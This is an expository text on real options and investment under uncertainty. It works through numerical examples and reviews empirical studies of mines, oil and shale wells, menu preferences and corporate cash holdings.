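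Suppose a plant costs 100 and takes a year to build, and its market will disappear in six years. A year from now the firm will learn whether the yearly income is high or low, which are equally likely. If the firm starts today, it can earn five years of income or sell the finished plant for 50. If it waits for the news, it can earn only four years of income. These values leave out interest.

| Yearly income, high or low | Start today | Wait for the news |
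|---|---|---|
| 30 or 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 40 or 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 70 or −20 | 100 | 90 |

The average income is 25 in every row. A moderate increase in uncertainty makes waiting the better choice, as in the basic theory, but a larger increase makes it better to start today. In the last row, a firm that waits misses a year's income of 70 if the news is good, while a firm that starts today loses at most 50 if the news is bad.

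This result requires both the building time and the right to get out. If the firm could build overnight once it had the news, waiting would be worth 125 in the last row. If it had to run the plant whatever happened, starting today would be worth only 25. In Majd and Pindyck's model, uncertainty still delays investment, because the firm can pause construction and has no right to leave once the plant is running.

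Marmer and Slade looked for this effect in American copper mining between 1835 and 1986. A mine's smelter or leaching plant fixes its scale and takes about two years to build, and the owner can still postpone the opening or sell the mine when the work is nearly done. They identified 441 mines and used the 340 with opening dates after 1835. For each mine, they treated the copper price two years before opening as the price at which the owner decided to go ahead, and compared that year with the previous three, when the owner had not started.

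Owners were more likely to start building when the copper price had recently been more volatile. This held in every version the two economists estimated, including those that assumed one or three years of building. An increase of ten percentage points in volatility also went with a drop of about 6 cents a pound in the price owners required, when the average real price was 47 cents. The estimated drop is only about 2 cents without a correction for seeing a mine's required price only when its owner goes ahead.

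Marmer and Slade then fitted a version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model to the same mines. At average costs, the threshold first rises with volatility and then falls, and about 58% of the observations are in the range where it falls. For many of the largest mines, the threshold falls throughout.

The evidence that owners started early is stronger than the evidence that they did so because they could get out cheaply. The fitted model implies that an owner who left could recover about 97% of the investment, which Marmer and Slade call unrealistically high. They suggest that true volatility was higher than they could measure, or that owners could shrink a project during construction. That explanation for starting early relies on the 97% figure, but their simpler estimates don't.

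Every mine in the sample eventually opened, so the study shows when owners built, not how much. In a separate 2015 study, Slade found that fewer copper mines opened each year when uncertainty was higher. Both findings can be true if volatility speeds up projects already planned but sends other money to calmer industries.

### Investing to get the next choice

Acting early can also give a firm growth options, which are rights to invest further that it would not otherwise have. Suppose a retailer can open a shop abroad for 50 that will earn only 40, a loss of 10. By running the shop, the retailer will learn enough to open a chain there next year for 400. The chain will be worth either 600 or 200, with equal chance, and the retailer will know which before it pays. The right to open the chain is worth 100, so opening the first shop has a net value of 90.

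That calculation assumes that the retailer could not open the chain without the first shop. If it could open the chain anyway for 410, the shop would save it 10 half the time. That saving is worth 5 on average, which is less than the 10 the shop loses. The shop is worth opening only if it cuts the later cost by more than 20. Proposals that rely on growth options often give the value of the later opportunity but leave out this comparison.

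Uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and growth options, so it can either delay or encourage investment. *Real Options: Taking Stock and Looking Ahead* (Li, James and colleagues, 2007) reviews a model by Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti in which investing early brings lower costs and a larger market share later. If this advantage is large, more uncertainty favours investing early, because the possible gain grows while the loss is limited to what the firm spent. If the advantage is small, more uncertainty favours waiting.

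### Giving up an option on purpose

In all the cases so far, a firm with an extra right is at least as well off as one without it. This need not hold when other people react to what the firm can do, as a small entry game shows.

Firm A can build a plant for 100 this year. Firm B can build an identical one next year, once both firms know whether the market is worth 180 or 80. The two values are equally likely. If both firms build, they split the market evenly.

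If A builds now, B stays out, because even in a good market B would spend 100 on a plant worth 90. A's plant also costs 100 but is worth 130 on average, so A gains 30. If A waits, the market has an even chance of being good, and A then has an even chance of entering before B and gaining 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20, and A should build now. Without B, waiting would be worth 40, and A should wait.

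Suppose a buyer guarantees to take A's plant for 95 next year and move the equipment elsewhere. If the market is good and B builds, A can keep a plant worth 90 or sell it for 95, so A will sell. B knows this, so it builds and gains 80 from having the whole market, while A loses 5. If the market is bad, A sells and again loses 5. The guarantee would add 7.5 to the value of A's plant if B did not exist, but here it turns a gain of 30 into a loss of 5. A should refuse the guarantee and make sure B knows.

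Commitment can also backfire. Han Smit and Lenos Trigeorgis found that its effect depends on how the rival responds. If firms compete on quantity, as in the entry game, one tends to retreat when the other expands. If they compete on price with slightly different products, a firm that invests in cheaper production will lower its price, and its rival will usually do the same. The firm that invested may then be worse off than if it had kept its higher costs.

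The deterrent may not last, either. Novy-Marx argues that a large firm can permanently shut out a smaller one by overbuilding only if demand never grows, nothing is uncertain and plants never wear out. Otherwise new openings keep appearing, and the smaller firm invests early to keep the larger one from taking them. A firm may not need to commit everything at once. In Ruble's *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost* (2019), a firm that can spend in small steps spends just enough to deter its rival from entering, then starts selling at the time it would have chosen without a rival.

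Giving up a right can reassure a partner as well as deter a rival. Suppose a supplier must spend 60 on tools that fit only one carmaker's model, and will receive 100 if the carmaker buys its parts. If there is an even chance that the carmaker will switch to another supplier, the expected revenue is only 50, so the supplier doesn't buy the tools. If the carmaker signs a contract to pay whether or not it takes the parts, the supplier expects to gain 40 and buys the tools. The carmaker gives up its freedom to switch without paying because the supplier would not otherwise make the parts.

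When a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an early investment can also persuade customers that its standard will succeed. Li and colleagues report simulations of such products by Lihui Lin and Kulatilaka, in which the value of investing early often exceeded the value of waiting when uncertainty was high.

### When delay cannot be undone

The theory so far treats waiting as the reversible choice, since a firm that has not built can still build. In climate policy, both waiting and acting are hard to reverse. If a government delays cutting emissions, it keeps its money, but much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries unless somebody pays to remove it. If it cuts now and warming turns out to do little harm, it can't fully recover the money it spent on equipment. Pindyck's 2000 paper on the timing of environmental policy describes these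 as two irreversibilities, the first a reason to act sooner and the second a reason to wait.

This example shows how they are weighed in models. Suppose cutting emissions costs 100, whether now or in ten years. The harm from carbon is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the government will learn which in ten years. Leaving out interest, the cuts would prevent these damages:

| | From this decade's carbon | From later carbon |
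|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 200 |
| Mild | 10 | 20 |

Cutting now costs 100 and prevents 145 of damage on average, so its NPV is 45. Waiting, and cutting only if the harm is severe, has a 50% chance of gaining 200 − 100, so it is worth 50, or 5 more than cutting now. Waiting saves 70 if the harm is mild, because the cuts would cost 70 more than the damage they prevent, but it loses 60 if the harm is severe, because it is then too late to prevent the damage from this decade's carbon.

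Changing either irreversibility changes the answer. If the government could sell the equipment for 40 when the harm proved mild, cutting now would be worth 55. If it could remove this decade's carbon for, say, 15 after learning that the harm was severe, waiting would be worth 72.5. If this decade's carbon would do 80 of damage in the severe case instead of 60, cutting now would be better, worth 55 compared with 50 for waiting. Uncertainty about climate damage therefore doesn't justify delay by itself.

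In larger models, the sunk cost of cutting emissions often matters more than the irreversibility of emitting. Charles Kolstad reached this result in the 1990s. To see why, suppose we emit 40 units of carbon this decade and then learn that we should emit only 60 in all. We can still limit the rest to 20. We will have emitted too much only if the right total turns out to be below 40. Equipment for cutting emissions, by contrast, is partly wasted whenever the harm proves milder than expected. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning more can justify either higher or lower emissions today, depending on the model.

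Kolstad's reasoning is weaker if late cuts are much more expensive than early ones, or if damage jumps at some level of warming, as it might if an ice sheet became certain to melt. In the second case, people might not learn that warming had passed that level until further cuts could no longer help.

Delay can also involve sunk costs. A power company that puts off clean power may have to replace a worn-out coal station with a new one, which will cost as much to abandon as a wind farm and emit carbon for decades. Repairing the old station to run for another five years commits the company to much less, even if the electricity costs more.

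## Whether firms act as the theory says

The theory predicts the direction, size and timing of firms' response to uncertainty. If it is right, firms invest less readily when the future becomes more uncertain, hold back by a particular amount, and start each project when its value reaches the threshold. Evidence for one prediction doesn't settle the others, because a firm could invest less readily as uncertainty rises and still start every project too early.

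Most of the tests use mines and wells. Economists can see when the owner went ahead with a project, roughly what it cost, what the product sold for, and often which projects the owner left alone.

### Gold mines that close and reopen

In *When are real options exercised?* (1999), Moel and Tufano used data on 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 to test the model of a mine that can close and reopen. They searched company announcements and press reports to find out when and why each mine had closed, since mines also close because of floods, strikes or a lack of ore. Of these mines, 213 closed at least once, but owners blamed a low gold price for only 86 of the closures. Ten mines reopened for economic reasons.

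They then estimated how the chance that a mine was open depended on the gold price, its volatility, the interest rate, and the mine's costs and reserves. All of these mattered, as the model implies. The effect of volatility is the strongest evidence for the model, because an owner who recalculated the NPV every year and closed the mine when it turned negative would ignore volatility. A mine was also much more likely to be open if it had been open the year before, as expected if closing and reopening are costly. That is weaker evidence, since some mines may stay open year after year because of unrecorded advantages.

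Contrary to the model, which treats each mine separately, a firm's decision to shut a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were. Moel and Tufano found little sign that this came from nearby mines sharing facilities, and suspected that it reflected how companies divide money among their operations. In the published article, Moel and Tufano (2002) still concluded that the model is a useful description of openings and closures, and that firm-specific factors matter too.

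They also point out that any reluctance to close a mine, whatever its cause, can go into the model as an extra closing cost. This makes the theory hard to refute with data on closures alone, because if an owner keeps a mine open at a price where closing is optimal under the model, an economist can always suppose that closing costs more than it seemed to.

Other evidence on direction is mixed. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2010), Ryan Kellogg (not the Kellogg of the Agouron valuation) reviewed earlier evidence before adding his own. Results from studies of offshore oil fields, gold mines and refineries differed on whether volatile prices reduced investment, and he counts Moel and Tufano's published article among those without strong evidence that changes in volatility had an effect. In a survey of Italian companies by Luigi Guiso and Giuseppe Parigi, firms whose managers were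 less sure of future demand tended to invest less. In John List and Michael Haigh's experiment on investment timing, both students and professional traders generally responded to uncertainty about the payoff.

### How much oil firms cut back

Kellogg thought the way economists measured uncertainty might explain the mixed results. The earlier studies of oil, gold and refining used past price changes, but a firm deciding whether to drill cares about future ones.

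Kellogg studied infill wells, which firms drill late in the life of an oil field to reach pockets of oil that older wells missed. These wells suit the theory unusually well. A firm can recover almost nothing of the drilling cost. A well yields about half its value in roughly its first 18 months, so 18-month oil futures give a market estimate of the price the firm will get. No driller in Texas is large enough to affect the oil price. Kellogg kept only fields that a single firm operated, so no firm was racing a rival. This left 1,150 wells that 453 firms drilled in 663 fields between 1993 and 2003, and another 6,637 fields where nobody drilled an infill well. Most of the firms were small, and the typical one drilled a single well in that period.

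The oil price crashed in 1998. By the beginning of 2000 the expected price was higher than before the crash, but drilling had recovered to only about two-thirds of its earlier level. Volatility, which Kellogg inferred from the prices of options on oil futures, had jumped at the end of 1998 and stayed high. Over the whole period, each extra dollar in the expected price was associated with a 4.1% greater chance that a firm would drill a given well, and each extra percentage point of volatility with a 3.1% smaller chance.

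To judge the size of the response, Kellogg needed to know how much drilling should have fallen. He calculated the best rule for a firm that decides every month whether to drill, given the oil price, the rent for a drilling rig and the volatility. Then he allowed for firms that react to volatility more or less strongly than the best rule requires. If the options market expects a volatility of $\sigma_m$, the firm acts as if volatility were

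$$\sigma = 12.3\%\times\left(\frac{\sigma_m}{12.3\%}\right)^{\beta},$$

where 12.3% is the typical market figure in the first year of his data. A firm with a $\beta$ of 1 shares the market's expectation and responds to it correctly, and a firm with a $\beta$ of 0 ignores every change. If the market's figure doubles to 24.6%, a firm with a $\beta$ of 0.5 acts as if volatility had risen only to 17.4%.

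The value of $\beta$ that best reproduced the monthly drilling was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.06. Kellogg doubts that such small firms solve equations to reach this result. He suggests they use rules of thumb that come close, because mistakes are expensive.

The estimate of $\beta$ depended heavily on how he measured volatility. When he used the volatility of the previous 12 months, $\beta$ fell to 0.29, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A standard statistical forecast from past prices gave 0.55. An economist using only past prices would have concluded that Texas drillers hardly responded to uncertainty. Either the firms watched the options market or they knew much the same things as the people who trade there. Other assumptions mattered less. A discount rate of 10.5% instead of 12.5% gave a $\beta$ of 0.89, and a rate of 14.5% gave 1.15. If the firms expected volatility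 to return to normal, $\beta$ was 1.30, which means they were overreacting.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends heavily on the jump in volatility in 1998. If something else also made drilling less attractive from then on, its effect would be wrongly attributed to volatility. When Kellogg allowed for a permanent shift in July 1998 from an unknown cause, the simple statistical relation between volatility and drilling was no longer significant. In the full model the best-fitting $\beta$ was still 1.06, but a $\beta$ of 0.42 fitted almost as well.

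He looked for possible causes of such a shift. There is no obvious reason why the remaining sites would suddenly have become worse, and the output of the 162 wells he could match to production records shows no clear drop. Firms might have dismissed engineers and geologists during the crash and been unable to replace them, but by 2001 more of them were working in Texas than in 1998. These checks make a full response more likely than a partial one, but they don't rule out a partial one.

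Kellogg estimates the cost of ignoring volatility from one worked example. A firm expects a well to yield 17,000 barrels at $30 a barrel, and drilling costs $412,585. If volatility is 34% but the firm still assumes 12.3%, it drills and expects a profit of $97,414. The right to wait is worth $148,000, so the firm loses about a third of the site's value. Kellogg reports this as a 52% gain from waiting because he compares it with the lower figure. The example combines a high price with high volatility, so it shows how large the loss can get, not what a typical driller would lose. The published version, Kellogg (2014), calls the cost economically significant and confirms the findings on the size of the response and on options prices.

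### Whether firms drill at the right moment

Kellogg's method measures how firms respond to changes in volatility. It cannot show whether they drill at the right value, because he has to infer the quality of most sites from the drilling itself. If every firm in Texas drilled too early, the model would overestimate the quality of the sites.

Shale gas in Oklahoma allows a more direct test. A firm with one producing well on a square mile keeps the right to drill more wells there for as long as the first one produces, which is usually 20 years or more. The first well's output is a good guide to the next one's. Economists can therefore use the standard formula to calculate, for each square mile, the value of a new well and the threshold for drilling it.

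*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2017) found that firms in one shale field drilled far earlier than real options theory implies they should. The average NPV of a well when the firm drilled it was $1.25 million, 52% below the theory's threshold for drilling. Under other reasonable assumptions, the shortfall ranged from 32.5% to 76.2%. Firms that drilled had waited 22 months on average, though they could have waited 20 years.

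Two years later, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019) extended the data to every shale gas field in Oklahoma, and the average shortfall fell from about half to less than a fifth. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their averages, and the final row also uses the standard formula for the value of the right to wait.

| | 2017 draft | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares where a firm could drill more wells | 819 | 2,853 |
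| Squares where it did | 306 | 680 |
| Average NPV when drilled, $ million | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| NPV at the threshold, $ million | 2.60 | 2.34 |
| Shortfall | 52% | 18% |
| Value lost on the average well, $ million | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The two bottom rows differ so much because the distance to the threshold is not the same as the loss from acting early. A firm that waited would have had only a chance of $2.60 million at some later date. By the formula, that chance was worth about $1.47 million, so drilling cost the firm about 15% of the right's value. The 2017 draft therefore overstates the loss when it describes the 52% as option value that firms forgo. In the 2019 version, the average well was so close to its threshold that drilling lost only about $25,000. Some wells were much further away, and the loss grows faster than the distance. The median gap was $0.87 million, about twice the average,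 and drilling at that distance loses around $100,000.

Décaire, Gilje and colleagues (2020) emphasise a different result in the published article, that a firm's neighbours affect when it drills, and they don't mention a shortfall in the abstract. Eight other squares surround each square, often with other operators. In the 2019 version, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in rivals' drilling on those squares made a firm between 11% and 38% more likely to drill in a given month. A typical rise in the gas price made it 26% more likely, and one in volatility made it 14% less likely, so the neighbours mattered about as much as these standard inputs.

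Neighbours might drill at the same time because they share the same good rock. To deal with this, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that firms cannot drill all their good sites at once. Suppose two rivals own equally good sites next to yours. One has four better sites elsewhere, so it will drill next to you late. The other has no better site, so it will drill there soon. The difference in timing comes from their other land, not from the rock near you. Using only differences of this kind, they still found that firms followed their neighbours, and the effect was larger than before. The effect of volatility was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

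Firms probably follow their neighbours because they learn from them. Drillers in Oklahoma must disclose their wells' depth and the chemicals they used, so a firm can learn from a neighbour's well how to get more gas out of its own. Firms responded mainly to experienced neighbours. On squares next to a rival's new wells, the second well produced about 14% more than the first well's output would suggest. If firms expected this extra output, their wells were worth more than the basic calculation allows, and the share of these wells that look premature falls from 57% to 44%. Firms may also have known more about their rock than the first well revealed, which would have the same effect on the calculation.

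A firm that can learn from its neighbours also has a reason to let them go first, as when two firms each hope the other will enter a market first. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* examines this incentive, again with infill wells, where a neighbour's drilling gives a firm information without draining the firm's gas.

The remaining 44% might not all be mistakes. The thresholds assume that the gas price has no tendency to return to a particular level. In Kellogg's data, oil futures implied that traders expected the oil price to return towards about $20 a barrel, and this kind of tendency lowers the threshold. If gas prices behave the same way, some of the wells that look early were drilled at the right time.

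Canadian copper mines give a more favourable result on timing. Harchaoui and Lasserre's *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the price at which these mines added capacity with the trigger price that the theory implies. It found strong support for the theory on both when the mines added capacity and how much they added. Simulations in which the price reverts to a normal level suggested that the results were not very sensitive to the usual assumption about prices. This is hard to reconcile with the American copper mines that opened sooner when prices were volatile, though the American study measured how volatility affects the opening date, while Harchaoui and Lasserre tested whether the theory fits when it allows firms to choose the size of the project.

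Firms may also take options into account when they buy assets. In 1988 James Paddock, Daniel Siegel and James Smith valued offshore oil leases as options and compared the results with companies' bids. Kellogg reports that the option method predicted lease values better than the traditional NPV. Part of this advantage could come from optimistic bidding, since a lease goes to the highest bidder, who often has the most optimistic estimate of the oil. An option is never worth less than the NPV, so any method that adds option value will come closer to high bids, even if they are high only because of optimism.

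Moel and Tufano cite similar evidence from other markets. Laura Quigg found that the value of waiting to develop land helps explain property prices. Philip Berger, Eli Ofek and Itzhak Swary found that investors seem to count the option to abandon a business when they value a company. Tufano found that models that ignore managers' flexibility overstate how much the value of small, high-cost gold mines changes with the gold price. This is consistent with those mines being able to close when the price falls, although he did not check whether they were the ones that closed.

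### Uncertainty or bad news

Bernanke supposed that uncertainty reduces investment across a whole economy. Kellogg's review found that studies testing this generally link more volatile share prices or interest rates to lower output or investment. But uncertainty and bad news usually occur together, and share prices swing most when they are falling, so it is hard to tell which of the two reduces investment.

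The widget factory example shows why the effects of lower expected prices and greater uncertainty are hard to tell apart. Suppose the firm is about to build because it expects a price of either 250 or 150 next year. Then a crisis lowers the average price and widens the range, and either change could make the firm wait.

| Next year's price | Build now | Wait | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or 150, before the crisis | 600 | 545 | Build |
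| 200 or 100, if only the average fell | 100 | 273 | Wait |
| 300 or 100, if only the range widened | 600 | 773 | Wait |
| 250 or 50, after the crisis | 100 | 523 | Wait |

Either change alone would stop the firm from building, so someone who sees only that the firm stopped cannot tell which one caused it. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues argued in 2010 that studies which measure the bad news poorly will therefore attribute some of the news's effect to uncertainty. John Leahy and Toni Whited had noted another problem, that share prices vary for many reasons unrelated to the next project a firm might start.

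Kellogg could separate the effect of volatility from that of the expected price because oil has a market for each. Futures prices indicate the expected price and option prices indicate the volatility, and in 2000 both were high. Few industries have either market. Better data would not entirely remove the difficulty, because the two effects are linked. Under the bad news principle, uncertainty delays investment only through the possible bad outcomes, and making a bad outcome worse also lowers the average unless a better good outcome offsets it.

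One way to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of bad news is to look for a rebound. Firms that pause because of uncertainty still have their projects and should return to them once it clears, while bad news need not be followed by a recovery. In 2009 Nicholas Bloom found that jumps in stock market volatility were followed by a quick drop in output and employment and then a rebound, which is what a model of firms pausing would produce. A temporary fall in demand could have a similar effect, so the rebound is evidence for the theory but not proof.

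The theory also predicts that an uncertain firm will respond less to a rise in demand, because it values the chance to wait and see whether the rise lasts. Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen tested this on British manufacturers in 2007. In the first year after a change in demand, investment responded about half as much in the most uncertain quarter of cases as in the least uncertain quarter. If this is right, a tax cut or subsidy meant to revive investment will have less effect in a crisis, when governments most want it to work.

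Trade policy combines all of these problems. In April 2025 the American government announced new tariffs on imports from most countries, then a week later suspended much of the increase for 90 days. A firm planning a factory that would use imported parts had a reason not to build at all, because its expected costs were higher. It also had reasons to wait, because the range of possible costs was wider and it might know more by a set date. In a 2020 study, Dario Caldara and colleagues measured uncertainty about trade policy from newspapers, companies' conference calls with investors and changes in tariffs, and found that American business investment fell when uncertainty rose. But they concluded that news of higher future tariffs and uncertainty about them both reduce investment, so a fall in investment after a tariff threat does not by itself measure option value.

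### How many managers use the methods

Most firms do not calculate option values, even if they behave roughly as the theory implies. In a survey of finance chiefs at American and Canadian companies that John Graham and Campbell Harvey published in 2001, about 27% said they always or almost always took real options into account when assessing a project, and about 75% said the same of NPV. In a 2007 study by Stanley Block, 40 of the 279 large American companies that replied, or 14%, said they used real options. The two questions are not equivalent, because a manager can take flexibility into account without using an option formula.

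A firm can roughly follow the theory by demanding a return well above its cost of capital. In a 1995 survey of petroleum engineers who value oil and gas properties, which Kellogg used for his discount rate, the median rate that firms applied was 12.5%. In the standard case, a firm should invest once first-year income reaches 8% of the project's cost if volatility is 20%, 11% if it is 30%, and 15% if it is 40%. If a firm always demands 11% and the project is not yet worth starting, the firm loses about 7% of the value of its right to invest when volatility is 20% and about 3% when it is 40%. It loses more than half when volatility is only 10%, because such a steady project will rarely reach 11%.

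A fixed hurdle of this kind can produce sensible timing on average, but it cannot produce the response that Kellogg measured, because it does not change with volatility. His drillers must have been adjusting somehow, perhaps by putting off the less promising wells when the oil market was volatile, though nobody has observed them doing so. The review *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management* found that researchers still do not know which traits of managers affect whether they notice or use an option, or how different kinds of uncertainty combine to influence them.

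How much this matters depends on how the theory is used. Forecasting next year's investment requires the direction and rough size of the change, and the Texas wells are the best evidence for those, though they come from one industry and largely one episode. Someone who defends a particular firm's delay is claiming that the firm has its timing right, and the shale wells do little to support that claim. Most of the shale firms drilled before the threshold was reached, so if they are typical, a firm still waiting well above it would be unusual.

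## How much general resource to hold when its future use is unknown

The firms discussed so far knew what they might invest in, such as a factory or a well, and were unsure only whether it would be profitable. But people also save money before they know what they will spend it on. Money, energy and computing power are general resources, meaning they can serve many ends. How much of a general resource to hold depends on how many ends it could serve, how much those ends differ in value, and what it costs to keep.

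### Preferring a larger menu

Economists usually describe a planner as ranking complete plans for the future, which assumes that the planner already knows what it will want. Koopmans (1962) tried to drop that assumption in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. He explained at a conference the following year, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that he wanted to express formally a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. A planner might give up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future", for instance by building equipment that can make many kinds of goods, even though other equipment would be cheaper if the planner knew which goods people would want. Koopmans admitted that his speculations had not gone very far and thought the idea would be hard to formalise.

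Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, formalised the preference for flexibility by looking at how people choose between menus when they will pick one item later. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the dish they turn out to want is worth 10 while the other is worth 4. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10 because they can always pick the dish they want. Ordinary choice theory values a menu at its best single item, so it cannot explain why somebody would strictly prefer the menu with both.

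Kreps assumes that a person's ranking of menus obeys three axioms:

- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are consistent with one another.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from its items.
- If adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first does not improve that one either.

Suppose we add a soup that is worth 6 in either mood. It raises the value of the salad menu from 7 to 8, because the person will have soup when they don't want salad. It adds nothing to the menu with salad and steak, so by the third axiom it adds nothing to any menu that includes both.

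Kreps proved that a person whose ranking obeys these axioms behaves as if they had a list $S$ of possible future tastes and valued a menu $M$ at

$$v(M)=\sum_{s\in S}\;\max_{z\in M}\,U(z,s),$$

where $U(z,s)$ is the worth of item $z$ under taste $s$. For each possible taste, the person takes the best item on the menu, then adds up the results. Power, in some theorems about artificial agents, is an average of this kind over many possible goals.

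We cannot tell from the formula how likely the person thinks each taste is. Suppose the chance of the steak mood falls from a half to a quarter, but everything is worth twice as much in that mood. The salad mood becomes more likely, and everything is worth proportionally less in it. Each mood then contributes as much to the value of every menu as before, so the person ranks the menus the same way. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard models all have this problem, and solves it by letting the choice of menu also depend on outside events that an observer can see. Ahn and Sarver solve it by observing what the person eventually picks as well as which menu they chose. Their method can also show that a person has overlooked a future taste. Someone who never imagines wanting steak will see no reason to choose a menu because it includes steak.

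The person need not be able to write down the list of tastes. Nehring (1999) interprets a preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies that people expect but cannot describe in advance.

People sometimes prefer a smaller menu, which violates Kreps's second axiom. Someone on a diet may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert, because for them more options can be worse even when they are free. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxes Kreps's second and third axioms and still gets a sum over possible tastes, but some of the terms can now lower a menu's value.

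### How many uses are enough

Suppose a resource has $n$ possible uses. Each will turn out to be worth some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the value of one use says nothing about the others. The holder sees all the values and then picks the best. The chance that every use is worth less than $x$ is $x^n$, so the best one is worth on average

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

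The $n$th use therefore adds $\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$. The last column of the table assumes that it costs 0.02 to keep each use available.

| Number of uses | Average value of the best | Added by the last use | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.690 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.024 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.709 |

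The bottom row gives the gains from both the ninth and tenth uses. The holder should stop at six uses, because the seventh adds less than the 0.02 it costs. The best number of uses rises more slowly than the cost falls. At 0.005 a use, a quarter of the original cost, the best number is 13, about twice as many.

This rule depends on the uses differing in value. If all of them are worth the same in every future, the best of ten is worth 0.50 on average, the same as a single use, so money spent on the other nine is wasted. If there is an even chance that all the uses turn out equal and an even chance that they are independent, each extra use adds half as much as it would if they were always independent, and the holder should stop at four. If the uses are always independent but their values fall only between 0.4 and 0.6, the best number is two.

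Rare large successes, by contrast, make it worth keeping more uses open. Suppose the average value is still 0.5, but values have no upper limit and follow the exponential distribution, so most are small and a few are very large. The $n$th use then adds $0.5/n$, and about 25 uses are worth keeping instead of six. Someone who recommends keeping a great many options open should be able to explain why the best might be far better than the rest.

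The holder must also learn the values before choosing. Someone who has to pick blindly gets 0.50 however many uses there are.

### Flexibility and expected learning

Counting uses is a crude way to compare resources, since a resource with ten poor uses may be worth less than one with two good ones. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) call one position more flexible than another if, at any given switching cost, its holder can switch to every position that the other's holder can. Cash is more flexible than a steel plant, because the plant's owner has to sell it at a loss before buying anything else. Many pairs of positions cannot be ranked this way, such as a farm that can become a housing estate and a ship that can move to another trade route, because neither can do what the other can.

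Jones and Ostroy relate the value of flexibility to how much the holder expects to learn. For example, a company has 100 and can buy one of two machines, each costing 100. Next year one of them will turn out to be the right one, worth 130, and the other will be worth 60. A machine bought today also earns 10 in the first year, and the company can resell it for 60. Before the second year starts, the company gets a forecast of which machine is right. Ignoring interest, these are the values of the best plan if the company holds cash and if it buys a machine now.

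| Accuracy of the forecast | Hold cash | Buy a machine now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 105 |
| 60% | 102 | 105 |
| 70% | 109 | 105 |
| 80% | 116 | 106 |
| 100% | 130 | 120 |

Cash is the better choice if the forecast is right more than about 64% of the time. Above about 79%, a company that bought the wrong machine would find it worthwhile to replace it, so more accuracy no longer increases cash's advantage. The advantage stays at 10, which is the expected switching cost of 20 (a 50% chance of paying 40) minus the first year's income.

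### What generality costs

Equipment that can do many things usually does each less well than specialised equipment. Suppose a general-purpose machine makes either of two products for 12 a unit, while a specialised machine makes the first for 10 and the second for 18. The specialised machine is cheaper on average if customers are more than 75% likely to want the first product rather than the second. A planner who is fairly sure which product customers will want should therefore give up the flexibility that Koopmans described.

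The holder of a general resource also has to convert it into something specific before using it, and the conversion may be expensive when the need arises. In the spring of 2020, hospitals with plenty of money struggled to buy face masks because every other hospital wanted them too. A reserve of money protects its holder well against needs that other people don't share, but less well against a shortage that affects everyone.

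Most general resources lose value in storage. Batteries leak charge, and computer chips become outdated. American consumer prices were about 8% higher in 2022 than in 2021, so money in an account that paid no interest lost about 7% of its purchasing power.

Finally, a resource with many uses is useful to many people, and some of them will try to get it. Cash attracts thieves more than a steel plant does, but people also pursue it by legal means. In 2013 the investor David Einhorn sued Apple during a campaign to make it hand more of its $137 billion in cash and securities to shareholders. Sandy Klasa, William Maxwell and Hernán Ortiz-Molina found in 2009 that American firms in more unionised industries hold less cash, apparently so that unions have less to bargain for.

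### How much cash a company should hold

Cash is the easiest general resource to study, because companies publish how much they have. To see what the right amount depends on, suppose the gap between a company's spending and income next year follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million. Each dollar the company needs but doesn't have costs it 15 cents, because it must borrow on bad terms or drop a good project.

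Holding a dollar costs a company about one cent a year, mostly in tax. If Treasury bills pay 4% and the company pays 21% tax on the interest, it loses 0.84 cents that shareholders would have avoided by holding the bills themselves. The difference between the returns on bills and shares is the wrong measure of this cost, since shares earn more partly because they are riskier.

The company should add cash until the chance of needing the last dollar, multiplied by 15 cents, equals one cent. That happens when the chance is one in 15, which corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations on a bell curve, so the company should hold $150 million.

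| Case | Cash to hold, $ million |
|---|---|
| As above | 150 |
| Standard deviation of $200 million | 300 |
| A missing dollar costs 3 cents | 43 |
| Holding a dollar costs 4 cents | 62 |

The second row fits what American companies have done. Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz reported in 2009 that the average industrial firm's cash rose from 10.5% of its assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. They attributed much of the increase to riskier income, along with lower inventories and more spending on research.

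Cash does seem to help when outside financing is scarce. Ran Duchin, Oguzhan Ozbas and Berk Sensoy found that when the credit crisis began in 2007, investment fell most at firms with little cash or a lot of short-term debt. When the pandemic hit share prices in early 2020, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Kevin Rageth and Stulz found that the shares of financially flexible firms fell 9.7 percentage points less than those of inflexible firms in the same industry. Firms that hold more cash may also be better run, so cash may not account for the whole difference.

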